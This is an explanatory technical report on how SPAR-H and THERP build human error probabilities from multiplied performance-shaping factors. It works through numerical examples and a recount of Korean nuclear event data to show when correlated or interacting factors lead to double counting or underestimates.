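# Interdependence and double counting among performance-shaping factors

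## How error probabilities are built from performance-shaping factors

Human reliability analysis is the part of risk assessment that identifies where the people running a hazardous system could make errors and estimates how often they will. The field developed around nuclear power, and its methods are still geared towards control-room work, though there is now interest in using them in aerospace, defence, transport, mining, and oil and gas. Boring, Park and Ulrich (2019), in *Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents*, count roughly 60 methods, most of which focus on producing a numerical estimate.

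That number is an input to a plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which sets out the sequences of events that could end in an accident and calculates the likelihood of each sequence from the probabilities of its parts. Some parts are hardware failures, such as a pump that fails to start or a valve that sticks. Others are human failures, and for each of these the assessment needs a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined action. Boring and colleagues identify three actions that would each need such an estimate in the 2010 blowout at the Macondo well, which sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people: noticing that oil and gas were entering the well, closing the blowout preventer, and disconnecting the rig in the emergency.

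No one has records of thousands of crews facing the same accident, so analysts have to get error probabilities from other sources. The oldest method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), was set out by Swain and Guttman in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It consists largely of tables of example tasks and their error probabilities, from which the analyst picks the task most like the one being assessed. Other methods use decision trees or expert estimates. Looking up whole tasks works only if the tasks match closely, and *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes the approach as inflexible and prone to mismatches. The alternative is to start with a generic error probability and adjust it for the conditions people are working in.

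### SPAR-H and its eight factors

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a widely used method of this second type. Developers in Idaho wrote the first version in 1995 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk analysts and revised it in 1999 and 2005.

The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the mental work, from interpreting instruments to simply deciding to act. Action is carrying out the decision, such as by pressing a button or turning a dial. Each has a nominal error probability, which applies under ordinary conditions, before any adjustment. It is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

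The adjustments come from performance-shaping factors. A performance-shaping factor (from here on, a factor) is a condition of the person, the task or the surroundings that raises or lowers the chance of error. SPAR-H has eight. Each has a few levels, and each level carries a multiplier, the number by which that level multiplies the nominal error probability. These are the values of the 2005 version for a plant at power:

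| Factor | What the analyst judges | Adverse levels | Favourable levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Time available against time required | Barely adequate 10; inadequate: failure certain | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress and stressors | Mental stress, excessive workload, heat, noise, radiation | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Difficulty and ambiguity of the task in its setting | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
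| Experience and training | Practice and instruction relevant to the task | Low 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Existence and quality of written instructions | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics and human-machine interface | Displays, controls, labels, layout | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
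| Fitness for duty | Fatigue, illness, drugs, distraction | Degraded 5; unfit: failure certain | None |
| Work processes | Planning, communication, supervision, safety culture | Poor 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

A factor at its nominal level has a multiplier of 1 and changes nothing. Analysts also use 1 where they have too little information to judge. The rule for combining the ratings, as Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, state it, is a plain product:

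human error probability = nominal error probability × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

When a task has both a diagnosis part and an action part, the analyst computes the two separately and adds them. (If the sum comes near 1, the analyst subtracts the product of the two, so as not to count twice the cases in which both parts fail.)

This method is attractive because it lets an analyst estimate the probability of error in a task that nobody has ever observed, using only eight ratings and a multiplication. A similar method would be convenient for people who evaluate AI models. A model's error rate also varies with the conditions of its use, such as the wording of the prompt, the length of the text supplied with it or the tools available, and there are too many combinations to test. Evaluators could instead measure the effect of each condition once and multiply, if the method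 worked for models.

### A worked case

Suppose that an alarm sounds and a crew must work out what has gone wrong. The time available is just equal to the time the diagnosis requires, so the analyst rates available time as barely adequate, with a multiplier of 10. The crew is also under extreme stress, with a multiplier of 5. Everything else is nominal. Then

0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5

and the crew is as likely to fail as to succeed. The shortage of time alone would have given 0.1, and the stress alone 0.05. The action that follows the diagnosis hardly matters here. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to set aside enough time for the action first and leave the remainder to the diagnosis, so the action suffers only from the stress, and its 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 disappears beside the 0.5.

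The worksheet entries are the same whether the crew's stress comes only from the shortage of time or also has a separate source. If the crew is frightened only because time is short, and would be calm with another half hour, then a time multiplier that reflects how crews actually perform under time pressure already includes the effect of that fear. Multiplying by 5 for stress as well would be double counting, because one cause would raise the estimate more than once. But if the crew would be frightened anyway, because a release of radioactive material threatens the people in the room, leaving out the stress multiplier would make the estimate too low.

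Whaley and colleagues warn that stress "is not independent of other PSFs" (performance-shaping factors) and that it often results from limited time, high complexity, or poor procedures and training. They instruct analysts to find the main driver of performance and to rate several factors as adverse only where each is a driver "in its own right". If the available-time factor already reflects the time constraint, the analyst should minimize the effect of time on the stress rating. But they also place perceived time pressure under stress because it induces stress, which makes it hard to keep available time and stress separate. The definitions of the factors overlap in other places too.

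This advice is sensible, but it leaves the analyst to judge without any measurement that would settle the question. Three analysts could read the same guidance and agree on every observable fact about the crew, yet report different values because they disagree about what caused what. One may decide that the stress is a side effect and report 0.1. Another may find some stress left over, rate it high instead of extreme, and report 0.2. The third may focus on the threat of a release and report 0.5.

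Double counting can also push an estimate down. An obvious diagnosis takes little time, so the time available looks expansive because the diagnosis is obvious. Rating both factors gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001. This is also the lowest value that Whaley and colleagues suggest for any single human error probability, but their reason is different. At probabilities this low, remote possibilities that the calculation ignores, such as an operator's heart attack, begin to matter.

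Boring and colleagues point out that an analysis of a system still being designed does not usually assume that several conditions are bad at once, whereas an analysis of an accident includes every adverse condition that investigators have found. Double counting should therefore do the most harm in accident analyses, and Whaley and colleagues wrote their guidance for analysts who do many of them.

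### Where the multipliers came from

Whether it is right to multiply 10 by 5 depends on what each number originally measured. For a long time, the SPAR-H documents did not explain this clearly. In 2007, Boring and Blackman (Blackman had co-written the 1995 version) reconstructed the origins of the multipliers and traced most of the adverse ones to tables in THERP.

The time multipliers come from a THERP table on how likely a control-room crew is to fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a given period. The probability of failure is 1 at one minute, 0.1 at 20 minutes, 0.01 at 30 minutes, 0.001 at an hour and 0.0001 at a day. SPAR-H takes the 30-minute value as its nominal error probability for diagnosis. Its multiplier for barely adequate time is the 20-minute value divided by the 30-minute value, which is 10. That multiplier was derived from two lengths of clock time, but analysts now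 apply it to a ratio of time available to time required. A crew with 20 minutes to explain an abnormal event also very likely feels more pressure than a crew with 30. If the THERP figures include the effect of that pressure, the multiplier of 10 already accounts for some stress.

The stress multipliers come from a different table, which covers step-by-step tasks. For skilled staff, THERP doubles the error probability under moderately high stress ("heavy task load") and multiplies it by five under extremely high stress ("threat stress"). For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives a fixed error probability of 0.25 instead of a multiplier. SPAR-H kept the multiplier of 5, which gives 0.05 when time is nominal. The 5 in the worked case is therefore a figure for step-by-step tasks applied to diagnosis. It is uncertain even for step-by-step tasks. THERP acknowledges that data on extreme stress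 are scarce because such experiments are difficult to run and hard to justify ethically.

THERP does not treat complexity directly, so the developers derived multipliers of 2 and 5 from its table on simultaneous alarms, where the chance of a wrong response is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six.

Until 1999, available time, stress and complexity were a single factor. The 1995 version had six factors, one of which was "complexity, stress, and workload", and the analyst graded it by the level of threat and the time available. Under high threat its multipliers were 2 and 5, taken from the same two rows of the alarm table (four alarms and six alarms) that later supplied the multipliers for complexity. The developers then split the factor and gave each part its own multipliers. In 1995, unless time was altogether inadequate, the combined factor could multiply an estimate by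 at most 5. After the split, extreme stress and high complexity together multiply it by 25, and barely adequate time brings the total to 250. Multiplying the nominal 0.01 for diagnosis by 250 gives 2.5, so SPAR-H needs a correction formula to bring the result back below 1.

Splitting the single factor into time, stress and complexity lets analysts distinguish a simple task under threat from a complicated one in calm conditions. But Boring and Blackman cite no experiment that varied the three separately and showed that their effects multiply. In their table comparing the two versions, extreme stress and high complexity correspond to the same level of the old combined factor.

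Experience was handled similarly. In THERP, skilled and novice operators perform equally well when stress is very low, but heavy stress raises the error probability fivefold for skilled operators and tenfold for novices. SPAR-H turned this comparison into a separate multiplier that applies whether or not the operator is under stress. Its developers did separate the effect of stress from that of the interface in at least one case. For a misleading interface, they used a THERP probability of 0.05 rather than a related entry ten times as high, which Boring and Blackman note already included considerable stress.

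Where THERP provided no basis for a multiplier, the developers used expert judgement or borrowed from other methods. In 1995 they gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10 because they thought it about as harmful as poor training or missing procedures. Later versions draw on the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) for the factor that replaced crew dynamics. Several of the multipliers below 1 are also expert extrapolations, since THERP did not readily credit good conditions. Even when a multiplier had a source in THERP, that source did not always determine its value. One THERP entry doubles the error probability when written procedures are absent, yet SPAR-H used a multiplier of 10 for this condition in 1995 and 50 in 2005, by which time the developers had matched it to a different row.

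Boring and Blackman repeat a warning from the method's documentation that the underlying data may not combine by multiplication and that the factors do not necessarily "act orthogonally" (independently). They do not claim that the product rule has been validated, and they write that how closely the combinations and interactions of the factors match real human performance "remains an important question for further empirical study".

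## Four ways in which factors fail to be independent

Writers on human reliability often say that performance-shaping factors are not independent, but they mean different things by it. Park, Jung and Kim (2020), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, use "inter-relationship" for correlation, dependency, overlap and combined effects. De Ambroggi and Trucco (2011), in *Modelling and assessment of dependent performance shaping factors through Analytic Network Process*, more precisely distinguish two kinds of dependence. One factor can change the state of another, as when high stress makes poor attention more likely, or it can change how much another factor matters without changing its state. This distinction leaves out factors whose definitions overlap and factors that merely occur together. The four are worth separating because they distort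 an estimate in different ways, and some need not distort it at all.

### Definitional overlap

Two factors overlap in definition when one condition fits under both. Suppose an operator has to line up a set of valves and no written procedure exists for the job. SPAR-H puts the existence and quality of procedures under its procedures factor, but their use under work processes. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, point out that an operator who has no procedure cannot use one. The analyst could therefore apply the multiplier of 50 for an unavailable procedure, the multiplier of 5 for poor work processes, or both. If the action has a nominal error probability of 0.001, these choices give 0.05, 0.005 and 0.25 for the same situation.

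This kind of overlap comes from how the factors are defined. No experiment on operators could show which of the three answers is right, but better definitions would remove the problem. Overlap usually inflates the estimate, but it can also cause a condition to be left out. SPAR-H counts time pressure as stress, yet Laumann and Rasmussen found a SPAR-H guideline under which available time can also refer to it. An analyst could therefore leave time pressure out of both ratings, assuming each time that the other factor covers it.

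Stress overlaps with other factors the most, because nearly anything that makes a task harder can also cause stress. Laumann and Rasmussen conclude that SPAR-H's other seven factors cover all of its stress factor except "threat stress", the fear of physical or psychological harm.

### Co-occurrence

Two factors co-occur when they tend to be adverse in the same situations. On a night shift, for example, operators are tired and few supervisors are on site. The rota causes both conditions, and neither causes the other. In SPAR-H, an analyst would record the tiredness under fitness for duty and the shortage of supervisors under work processes, and could check each without looking at the other.

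The correlation can also be negative. If a plant gives its hardest jobs to its most experienced crews, high complexity and low experience will appear together less often than they would by chance.

Ratings can be correlated because two definitions share a condition or because two distinct conditions occur together, so correlation alone does not show which of these problems is present. Boring (2010), in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, examined SPAR-H analyses of incident reports and treated co-occurring ratings as evidence that the factors overlap. He found enough correlation to call the factors non-orthogonal, and thought this supported worries about double counting. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by first arranging the factors in a hierarchy with less overlap, so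 that any remaining pattern in the data would more plausibly reflect the conditions themselves.

### Causal influence

One factor can also cause another. Seeing that only ten minutes are left for a 15-minute job makes an operator anxious. In an example from Park and colleagues, a complex task imposes a high workload, and an analyst who rates complexity and workload separately may count the effect of complexity twice.

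The SPAR-H documentation grades how strongly each of its eight factors influences each of the others, and rates the influence of available time on stress as high. Park and colleagues describe the reverse influence as low, reasoning that the state of the plant determines how much time there is, but the table they reproduce from SPAR-H lists it as medium to high. The higher grade is defensible because SPAR-H compares the time available with the time required. A frightened crew cannot change the time available, but it may well need longer to do the job, in which case time pressure and stress would each make the other worse.

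When one factor influences another, the two are correlated, but counting how often they appear together can't show that influence is the reason. Short time and stress may appear together just as tired operators and absent supervisors do at night. Changing one factor can reveal the difference. Giving an anxious operator another half hour may reduce stress as well as time pressure, whereas adding supervisors at night will leave the operators just as tired.

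### Interaction

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In THERP, for example, inexperience multiplies the error probability by 1 when stress is very low and by 2 when it is heavy, so no single multiplier is right for both. SPAR-H uses 3 for actions, which is more than either THERP figure. Interaction is separate from correlation. If a plant assigned novices to calm and stressful jobs at random, inexperience and stress would be uncorrelated but would still interact.

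When two factors interact, their combined effect can be worse or less bad than the product of their separate effects. It is worse when, for example, a stressed operator who may have caught a slip by checking the work has no time to do so. It is less bad when a crew in a hurry may already have skipped the check that stress would have made it botch. Whether a pattern counts as an interaction depends on whether one measures effects on probabilities, their logarithms or the odds.

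Analysts can easily confuse interaction with causal influence. According to Park and colleagues, SPAR-H's documentation suggests that more experienced operators may tolerate stressful situations better. If this means that they feel less stress, experience causally influences stress, and the analyst should lower the stress rating. If it means that the same stress harms their performance less, experience interacts with stress, and the analyst should keep the rating but reduce the stress multiplier. An analyst who makes both adjustments and also applies SPAR-H's multiplier of 0.5 for high experience credits the crew's experience three times.

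Interaction is also easy to confuse with co-occurrence. Groth looks for "error contexts", combinations of factors that raise the chance of error beyond the net effect of the factors acting alone. This definition describes interaction, but she identifies the combinations by factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups variables that vary together. Two factors may appear together in many error reports simply because they often occur together in ordinary work, even if their effects multiply exactly. To tell the difference, one also needs to know how often the combination occurs without an error.

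### A population with correlated factors

A small calculation shows what a correlation does to an estimate. The population in it is invented, and the numbers are chosen for convenience.

Suppose that operators perform a task in a large number of situations. The nominal error probability is 0.001. Time is short in 20% of the situations, and the operators are under stress in 20%. Each condition multiplies the error probability by 5 when the other stays the same, and together they multiply it by 25, so there is no interaction on the scale the product rule uses. The correlation between the two conditions is 0.6. If they were independent, both would be present in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of situations. The correlation adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%, so both are present in 13.6%.

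| Situation | Share of situations | Error probability | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.6% | 0.001 | 15% |
| Short time only | 6.4% | 0.005 | 7% |
| Stress only | 6.4% | 0.005 | 7% |
| Both | 13.6% | 0.025 | 71% |

The 5 is a conditional multiplier, which is a factor's effect measured with the other factors held fixed. To find it, a researcher would have to compare operators who were short of time with equally stressed operators who were not.

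Now suppose that the researcher has no record of stress and simply compares all the short-time situations with all the others. Stress is present in 68% of the short-time situations (13.6 out of 20) but in only 8% of the others (6.4 out of 80). The short-time situations therefore have a higher error rate for two reasons, and the comparison gives

5 × (0.68 × 5 + 0.32 × 1) / (0.08 × 5 + 0.92 × 1) = 5 × 3.72 / 1.32 = 14.1

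This is a marginal multiplier, a factor's apparent effect when the other factors vary along with it. It accurately describes the example, where operators in short-time situations fail 14.1 times as often as the rest, with an average error probability of 0.0186 against 0.00132. Because the example is symmetrical, a researcher who studied stress without recording time would also find a multiplier of 14.1.

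When an analyst combines the two findings for a crew that is both stressed and short of time, the product rule gives a multiplier of 14.1 × 14.1 = 199 and an error probability of 0.199. The true multiplier is 25, and the true error probability is 0.025. The estimate is eight times too high because each multiplier already includes much of the other factor's effect.

When the correlation is negative, the same procedure underestimates the combined effect. If the correlation were −0.2 and everything else stayed the same, stress would be present in 4% of short-time situations and 24% of others, and each marginal multiplier would be 3.0. Their product would be about 8.8, roughly a third of the true 25.

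### The same correlation can make an estimate too low

A positive correlation can also lead to an underestimate. Suppose that the analyst has the right conditional multipliers and wants the average error probability over the whole population, as one might for a task that operators will perform under many different conditions. The true average is

0.001 × (0.736 × 1 + 0.128 × 5 + 0.136 × 25) = 0.0048

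An analyst who knows how common each factor is, but treats them as independent, will put both factors in 4% of situations, exactly one in 32% and neither in 64%. This gives

0.001 × (0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 5 + 0.04 × 25) = 0.0032

which is a third too low. Independence makes the combination look rare, and it is the combination that produces most of the errors.

Missing information causes a larger underestimate. Suppose the analyst knows that time is short but not whether the crew will be stressed. SPAR-H's convention of leaving an unknown factor at 1 gives an error probability of 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. But 68% of crews who are short of time are stressed, and the average error probability across all crews who are short of time is 0.0186, nearly four times as high. The convention treats stress as nominal even though the shortage of time is evidence that it is not.

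An interaction would matter more in this population than in one without the correlation. Suppose the error probability for crews facing both conditions were 0.05 instead of 0.025. The product rule would still give 0.025 for those crews, half the true value. The average over all situations would rise from 0.0048 to 0.0082. If the factors were independent, it would rise only from 0.0032 to 0.0042, because fewer crews would face both conditions.

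### Why correlation alone does not invalidate a product

The invented analysts so far have either used marginal multipliers or been unsure what conditions the crew faces. If an analyst instead has the conditional multipliers and knows that this crew is short of time and under stress, the product rule gives 0.001 × 5 × 5 = 0.025. This is exactly right, even though the correlation between the two factors is still 0.6.

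This holds for any correlation. Let *t* be 1 if time is short and 0 if it is not, and let *s* do the same for stress. The error probability for a crew in a known situation is

P(error given *t* and *s*) = 0.001 × 5^*t* × 5^*s*

and the average over the population is the sum, over the four combinations of *t* and *s*, of

P(*t* and *s*) × P(error given *t* and *s*)

The correlation affects only P(*t* and *s*), which is how common each combination is. It does not appear in the first formula at all. If the correlation were 0 or 0.9, there would be fewer or more crews facing both conditions, but each of them would still have an error probability of 0.025. (The argument assumes that the effects really do multiply. If there is an interaction on this scale, the product is wrong for that reason, and would be wrong without any correlation too.)

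Boring is right that correlated factors may be double counted, but a correlation cannot show that they have been. That depends on how the multipliers were obtained and on what the analyst knows about the crew. This weakens the inference from correlation to double counting, which is common in the literature.

### When short time causes stress

Multiplying the factors can still be correct when one influences the other. The example did not specify why stress and short time go together. Suppose short time raises crews' stress, and this accounts for the whole correlation. The table stays the same, and each multiplier of 5 is still the effect of one condition with the other held fixed, so 25 is still right for a crew that faces both.

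Giving the plant's crews more time reduces errors more if short time causes the extra stress than if the two merely coincide. If short time is the cause, stress in the affected situations falls from 68% to 8%, and the average error probability there falls from 0.0186 to 0.00132. If the two merely coincide, stress stays at 68%, and the error probability falls only to 0.00372. An analyst can therefore ignore the difference when estimating the current risk, but not when recommending an improvement.

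Double counting occurs when short time acts through stress. In a modified version of the example, short time does harm only by causing stress. A calm crew has an error probability of 0.001 and a stressed crew 0.005, however much time they have, so the multiplier for short time is 1 when stress is held fixed.

A researcher who compares short-time situations with the others will still find an effect, because more of the crews in them are stressed. The average error probability is 0.00372 in short-time situations and 0.00132 in the others, so short time appears to multiply error by 2.8. Comparing stressed crews with calm ones gives a factor of 5. An analyst who rates both factors as adverse and multiplies 2.8 by 5 counts the effect of short time twice, once as short time and once as stress. The resulting error probability is 0.0141 for a crew whose true figure is 0.005.

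The figure of 2.8 is still useful when the crew's stress level is unknown, because it allows for the stress that short time tends to bring. It applies to the 0.00132 average for crews with enough time, since some of those crews are stressed too. If the analyst knows whether the crew will be stressed, the stress rating is sufficient and short time adds nothing. The analyst must not combine a time multiplier that includes the resulting stress with a separate multiplier for that stress. This also holds in the more realistic case where short time does harm both directly and through stress, though the size of the overestimate then depends on how much of the harm comes through stress.

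This suggests a more definite version of Whaley and colleagues' "in its own right" test. To decide whether short time should have its own multiplier alongside stress, the analyst can ask whether a calm crew with too little time would make more errors than an equally calm crew with plenty. If it would, the ratio of the two error rates is the multiplier to use. Their guidance does not give this ratio, and SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time may already include some of the effect of stress.

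### What an analyst must know about a multiplier

A multiplier of 5 may therefore be right in one calculation and badly wrong in another. Before using it, the analyst has to know which situations were compared to estimate it and which other factors differed between them.

Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, show how much correlation between factors can change their multipliers. They reason that if errors rise fivefold where complexity is high, and complexity is correlated with stress, then part of the rise is due to stress, so the multiplier for complexity alone must be less than 5. Using a correlation that Park and colleagues measured in Korean event reports, they reduce SPAR-H's multipliers for high complexity and extreme stress from 5 to 2.59 each. Together, the two factors then multiply the error probability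 by 6.7 instead of 25.

Takao and colleagues assume that SPAR-H's multipliers are marginal, and if so their reasoning is sound. If the multipliers are conditional, 25 was correct and the correction makes the estimate almost four times too low. The complexity multiplier may be marginal, since it comes from THERP's alarm table and six alarms probably frighten a crew more than three do. But this is a guess about what the crews experienced, and Takao and colleagues note that the origin of the data behind THERP's multipliers is unclear.

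Newer methods have more data to draw on, but of mixed kinds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its IDHEAS-ECA method on a collection of evidence called IDHEAS-DATA. Its report on that collection lists operational records, simulator data, published experiments and expert judgement. Operational records are likely to yield marginal multipliers, unless someone recorded the other factors and adjusted for them. An experiment can yield conditional multipliers if the experimenter varies one factor and keeps the rest constant. The kind of multiplier that expert judgement yields depends on what the experts had in mind. When asked how much worse crews do under time pressure, one expert may imagine a calm crew and another a frightened one.

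Even a controlled experiment may hold some factors fixed and not others. Park and colleagues used data from a simulator in which six crews, three licensed for that type of plant and three not, each worked through the same six scenarios. Experience would therefore not confound a comparison of complex scenarios with simple ones. But the experimenters measured workload instead of setting it, so the comparison would include the effect of any workload that complexity added. The more complex scenarios also tended to leave the crews less time to spare. A multiplier for complexity taken directly from these error rates would be conditional on experience, but it would partly include the effects of workload and time. An analyst could multiply it by a separate factor for experience, provided that the two do not interact, but would risk double counting by also applying one for workload or time.

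The multiplier also depends on the levels at which the other factors were held. An experimenter who tests only skilled operators can get a valid conditional multiplier for stress, but if THERP's figures for novices are right, it will be half the size needed for novices. The nominal error probability also has to match the multiplier. In the invented population, the average error probability among crews with enough time is 0.00132, because some of them are stressed. An analyst who took this as nominal and multiplied it by 25 would get 0.033 instead of 0.025. Finally, the analyst needs to know what the researcher counted as stress or short time, since the multiplier may include conditions that the method assigns to a different factor.

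## Evidence that time pressure, stress and complexity occur together

The correlation of 0.6 between short time and stress in the invented population is close to the 0.651 that Park and colleagues report from Korean event reports on real nuclear plants. They found similar correlations between stress and complexity and between complexity and time. They appear to have calculated these figures in a way that makes several other factors look related when they are not. A recount weakens the links between time, stress and complexity only a little, though few events support them.

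### Korean reactor events

When a Korean reactor shuts down or a safety system starts unexpectedly, the regulator examines the plant's logs, interviews the operators and files a detailed report. Park and colleagues reviewed 222 such events from 2002 to 2017 and found operator errors in 64 of them. They coded each of SPAR-H's eight factors as 1 if the report mentioned it as contributing to the error, and as 0 otherwise.

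Procedures contributed to 47 of the 64 events, experience and training to 40, work processes to 32 and ergonomics to 23. The factors most often suspected of double counting were much less common. Complexity contributed to 12 events, stress to 11 and available time to 10. Fitness for duty contributed to the fewest, 4.

Park and colleagues then calculated correlations for all 28 pairs of factors and marked 26 as statistically significant. The highest was 0.651, between time and stress, followed by 0.646 between procedures and training. Complexity correlated at 0.588 with stress and 0.524 with time.

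A factor analysis of the same data put ergonomics, procedures, work processes and training in one group, and time, stress and fitness for duty in another. Complexity belonged to both. Park and colleagues interpret the first group as the design of the plant and its working arrangements, and the second as mental workload.

### Recounting the events

For factors coded 0 or 1, the correlation depends on only four numbers: the number of events *N*, the number *a* in which the first factor was present, the number *b* in which the second was present, and the number *j* in which both were. The formula is

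correlation = (*N* × *j* − *a* × *b*) / √(*a* × (*N* − *a*) × *b* × (*N* − *b*))

Park and colleagues publish *a*, *b* and the correlation, so anyone can choose a value for *N* and solve for *j*. The arithmetic from here on is original to this report.

One would expect *N* to be 64, since only those events had operator errors to explain. For time and stress, *a* is 10 and *b* is 11, and a correlation of 0.651 would then require

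*j* = (0.651 × 561 + 110) / 64 = 7.4

But *j* is a number of events and has to be whole. Seven shared events would give a correlation of 0.60 and eight would give 0.72, so no count produces the published figure. With all 222 events the result is

*j* = (0.651 × 2,218 + 110) / 222 = 7.0

With *N* at 222, all 28 published correlations give a number of shared events within 0.02 of a whole number.

Park and colleagues therefore seem to have included the 158 events without operator error, presumably with a 0 for every factor. A factor could score 1 only if it contributed to an operator error, so these events had to score 0 on every factor even if the procedures were poor or the crew was stressed.

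With the shared counts recovered, the correlations can be worked out again for the 64 events alone:

| Pair | Events with each factor | Events with both | Expected by chance in 64 | Published correlation | Correlation over 64 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and stress | 10 and 11 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.651 | 0.60 |
| Complexity and stress | 12 and 11 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.588 | 0.52 |
| Time and complexity | 10 and 12 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.524 | 0.45 |
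| Procedures and training | 47 and 40 | 31 | 29.4 | 0.646 | 0.12 |

The link between procedures and training nearly disappears. Both factors are common in the 64 events and absent, by construction, from the other 158, which alone makes them look related. Even if they had been independent within the 64 events, the calculation over all 222 would have given a correlation of 0.60. Adding the 158 events raises the correlation much less for rarer factors such as time and stress. If those two had been independent within the 64 events, the same calculation would have given only 0.12.

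The published correlations within the first of the two factor groups (ergonomics, procedures, work processes and training) range from 0.32 to 0.65. Over the 64 events, they range from −0.14 to 0.18, and the correlation between work processes and training is exactly zero. The group therefore probably reflects little more than whether an operator made an error. Only eight of all 28 pairs still have a correlation above 0.25, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 64 events, and each of the eight includes time, stress or complexity.

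The recount barely changes Takao and colleagues' adjustment for complexity and stress. With 0.52 in place of 0.588, their method reduces a multiplier of 5 to 2.67 instead of 2.59. The recount would matter more to an analyst adjusting SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for poor procedures to account for the correlation between procedures and training. The published correlation would reduce that multiplier to 2.5, but the recalculated one would reduce it only to 3.8.

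The surviving cluster is based on 10 to 12 events per factor, so a few judgements could change it considerably. If Park and colleagues had decided that stress did not contribute in two of the seven events where they coded both time and stress, the correlation would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.44. Overlapping definitions may also have raised the correlation, since a single remark in a report that the crew was rushed could justify a 1 for both time and stress.

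### What a collection of errors can show

The correlation over the 64 events, even if correct, describes only situations in which someone made an error. An analyst usually wants to know how often short time and stress coincide in all situations. Park and colleagues recognise that event reports select for combinations likely to lead to error. They assume that the factors are correlated whether or not an error occurs, and that this selection affects only the strength of the correlation.

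That assumption holds only in some cases, because a combination's share of the errors depends on both how common it is and how error-prone it makes people. If the effects of two factors multiply exactly, looking only at errors barely changes the correlation between the factors. In the invented population, the correlation was 0.6 across all situations and 0.61 among the errors. If the effects do not multiply exactly, looking only at errors can create a correlation where none exists or hide a real one. In another invented example, short time and stress are each present in 20% of situations, and each alone multiplies the error probability by 5.

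| Correlation in all situations | Multiplier when both are present | Correlation among errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 9 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 0.61 |

In the second row, the two conditions are unrelated in ordinary work, but their combination is twice as harmful as the product rule predicts, so it is over-represented among the errors. In the third row, the combination is less harmful than the rule predicts, and among the errors the two conditions seem to occur together less often than chance would predict. In the fourth row, a modest correlation in ordinary work almost disappears among the errors.

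So the correlation of 0.60 between time and stress might in principle come from interaction instead of co-occurrence. The counts suggest that interaction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Of the 64 events, 7 involved both factors, 3 involved short time only, 4 involved stress only and 50 involved neither. Multiplying the first number by the last, and dividing by the product of the middle two, gives

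(7 × 50) / (3 × 4) = 29

This ratio would be about 1 if the factors were unrelated. If their effects multiply exactly, the ratio is the same among errors as in all situations. If a combination is *k* times as error-prone as the product rule predicts, the ratio among errors is *k* times as large. So if short time and stress were unrelated in ordinary operation, crews facing both would have to fail about 29 times as often as the product rule predicts. With a nominal error probability of 0.001 and two multipliers of 5, they would fail 73% of the time instead of 2.5%, which is hard to believe. The figure of 29 is very uncertain because it depends on groups of 3 and 4 events, but the true ratio would have to be far smaller for interaction alone to explain it.

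This argument assumes the coding is accurate, but the coding depends on what the investigators wrote down. They report the conditions they think contributed to an error, so they leave out stress that seemed harmless. The factors will look negatively correlated if investigators stop at the first sufficient explanation, and positively correlated if they list everything that was wrong that day.

### A simulator experiment that includes successes

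The other half of Park and colleagues' study, a simulator experiment with six crews, avoids the selection problem because it includes all 36 runs, whether or not the crew made errors. The researchers measured workload on a rating scale and treated it as the counterpart of SPAR-H's stress factor.

The results differ considerably from those of the event reports. Workload had a correlation of only 0.053 with short time and 0.131 with complexity, neither statistically significant. Of the three links in the cluster, only the one between time and complexity appeared, at 0.394. Workload was more strongly correlated with crew inexperience (0.399) and with how much operators had to search and switch between screens (0.507).

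The correlation of 0.053 is not strong evidence against the cluster, because the crews were hardly ever short of time. Park and colleagues rated time as insufficient when a task took more than 80% of the time allowed for it, which happened in one of the 36 runs. They used SPAR-H's multipliers as the values for the correlation, so time was 0.1 in some runs, 1 in others and 10 in that one. A recalculation from their list of runs shows that this run accounts for 90% of the variation in the time values. The correlation therefore depends mostly on how heavy one crew found the workload in one scenario.

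The correlation between time and complexity has a different weakness. The choice of scenarios produced much of it, since two of the six scenarios were complex and both had a time limit, while two others had no time limit. The correlation is also unstable, rising from 0.394 to 0.64 when the single run with insufficient time is left out.

Park and colleagues' factor analysis of the simulator data put available time and experience in one group, although the correlation between the two was only 0.155. They suggest that time and experience may jointly determine how much time pressure operators feel, but warn that the design of the experiment may have produced the grouping.

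Park and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting how often crews made errors in following their procedures. For each run, they multiplied SPAR-H's values for experience, complexity and time, and this product had a correlation of 0.085 with the measured error rate. They then fitted a regression on two scores, one for each group of factors from the factor analysis, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.530 with those rates. They conclude that the regression on grouped factors is a feasible way to treat related factors.

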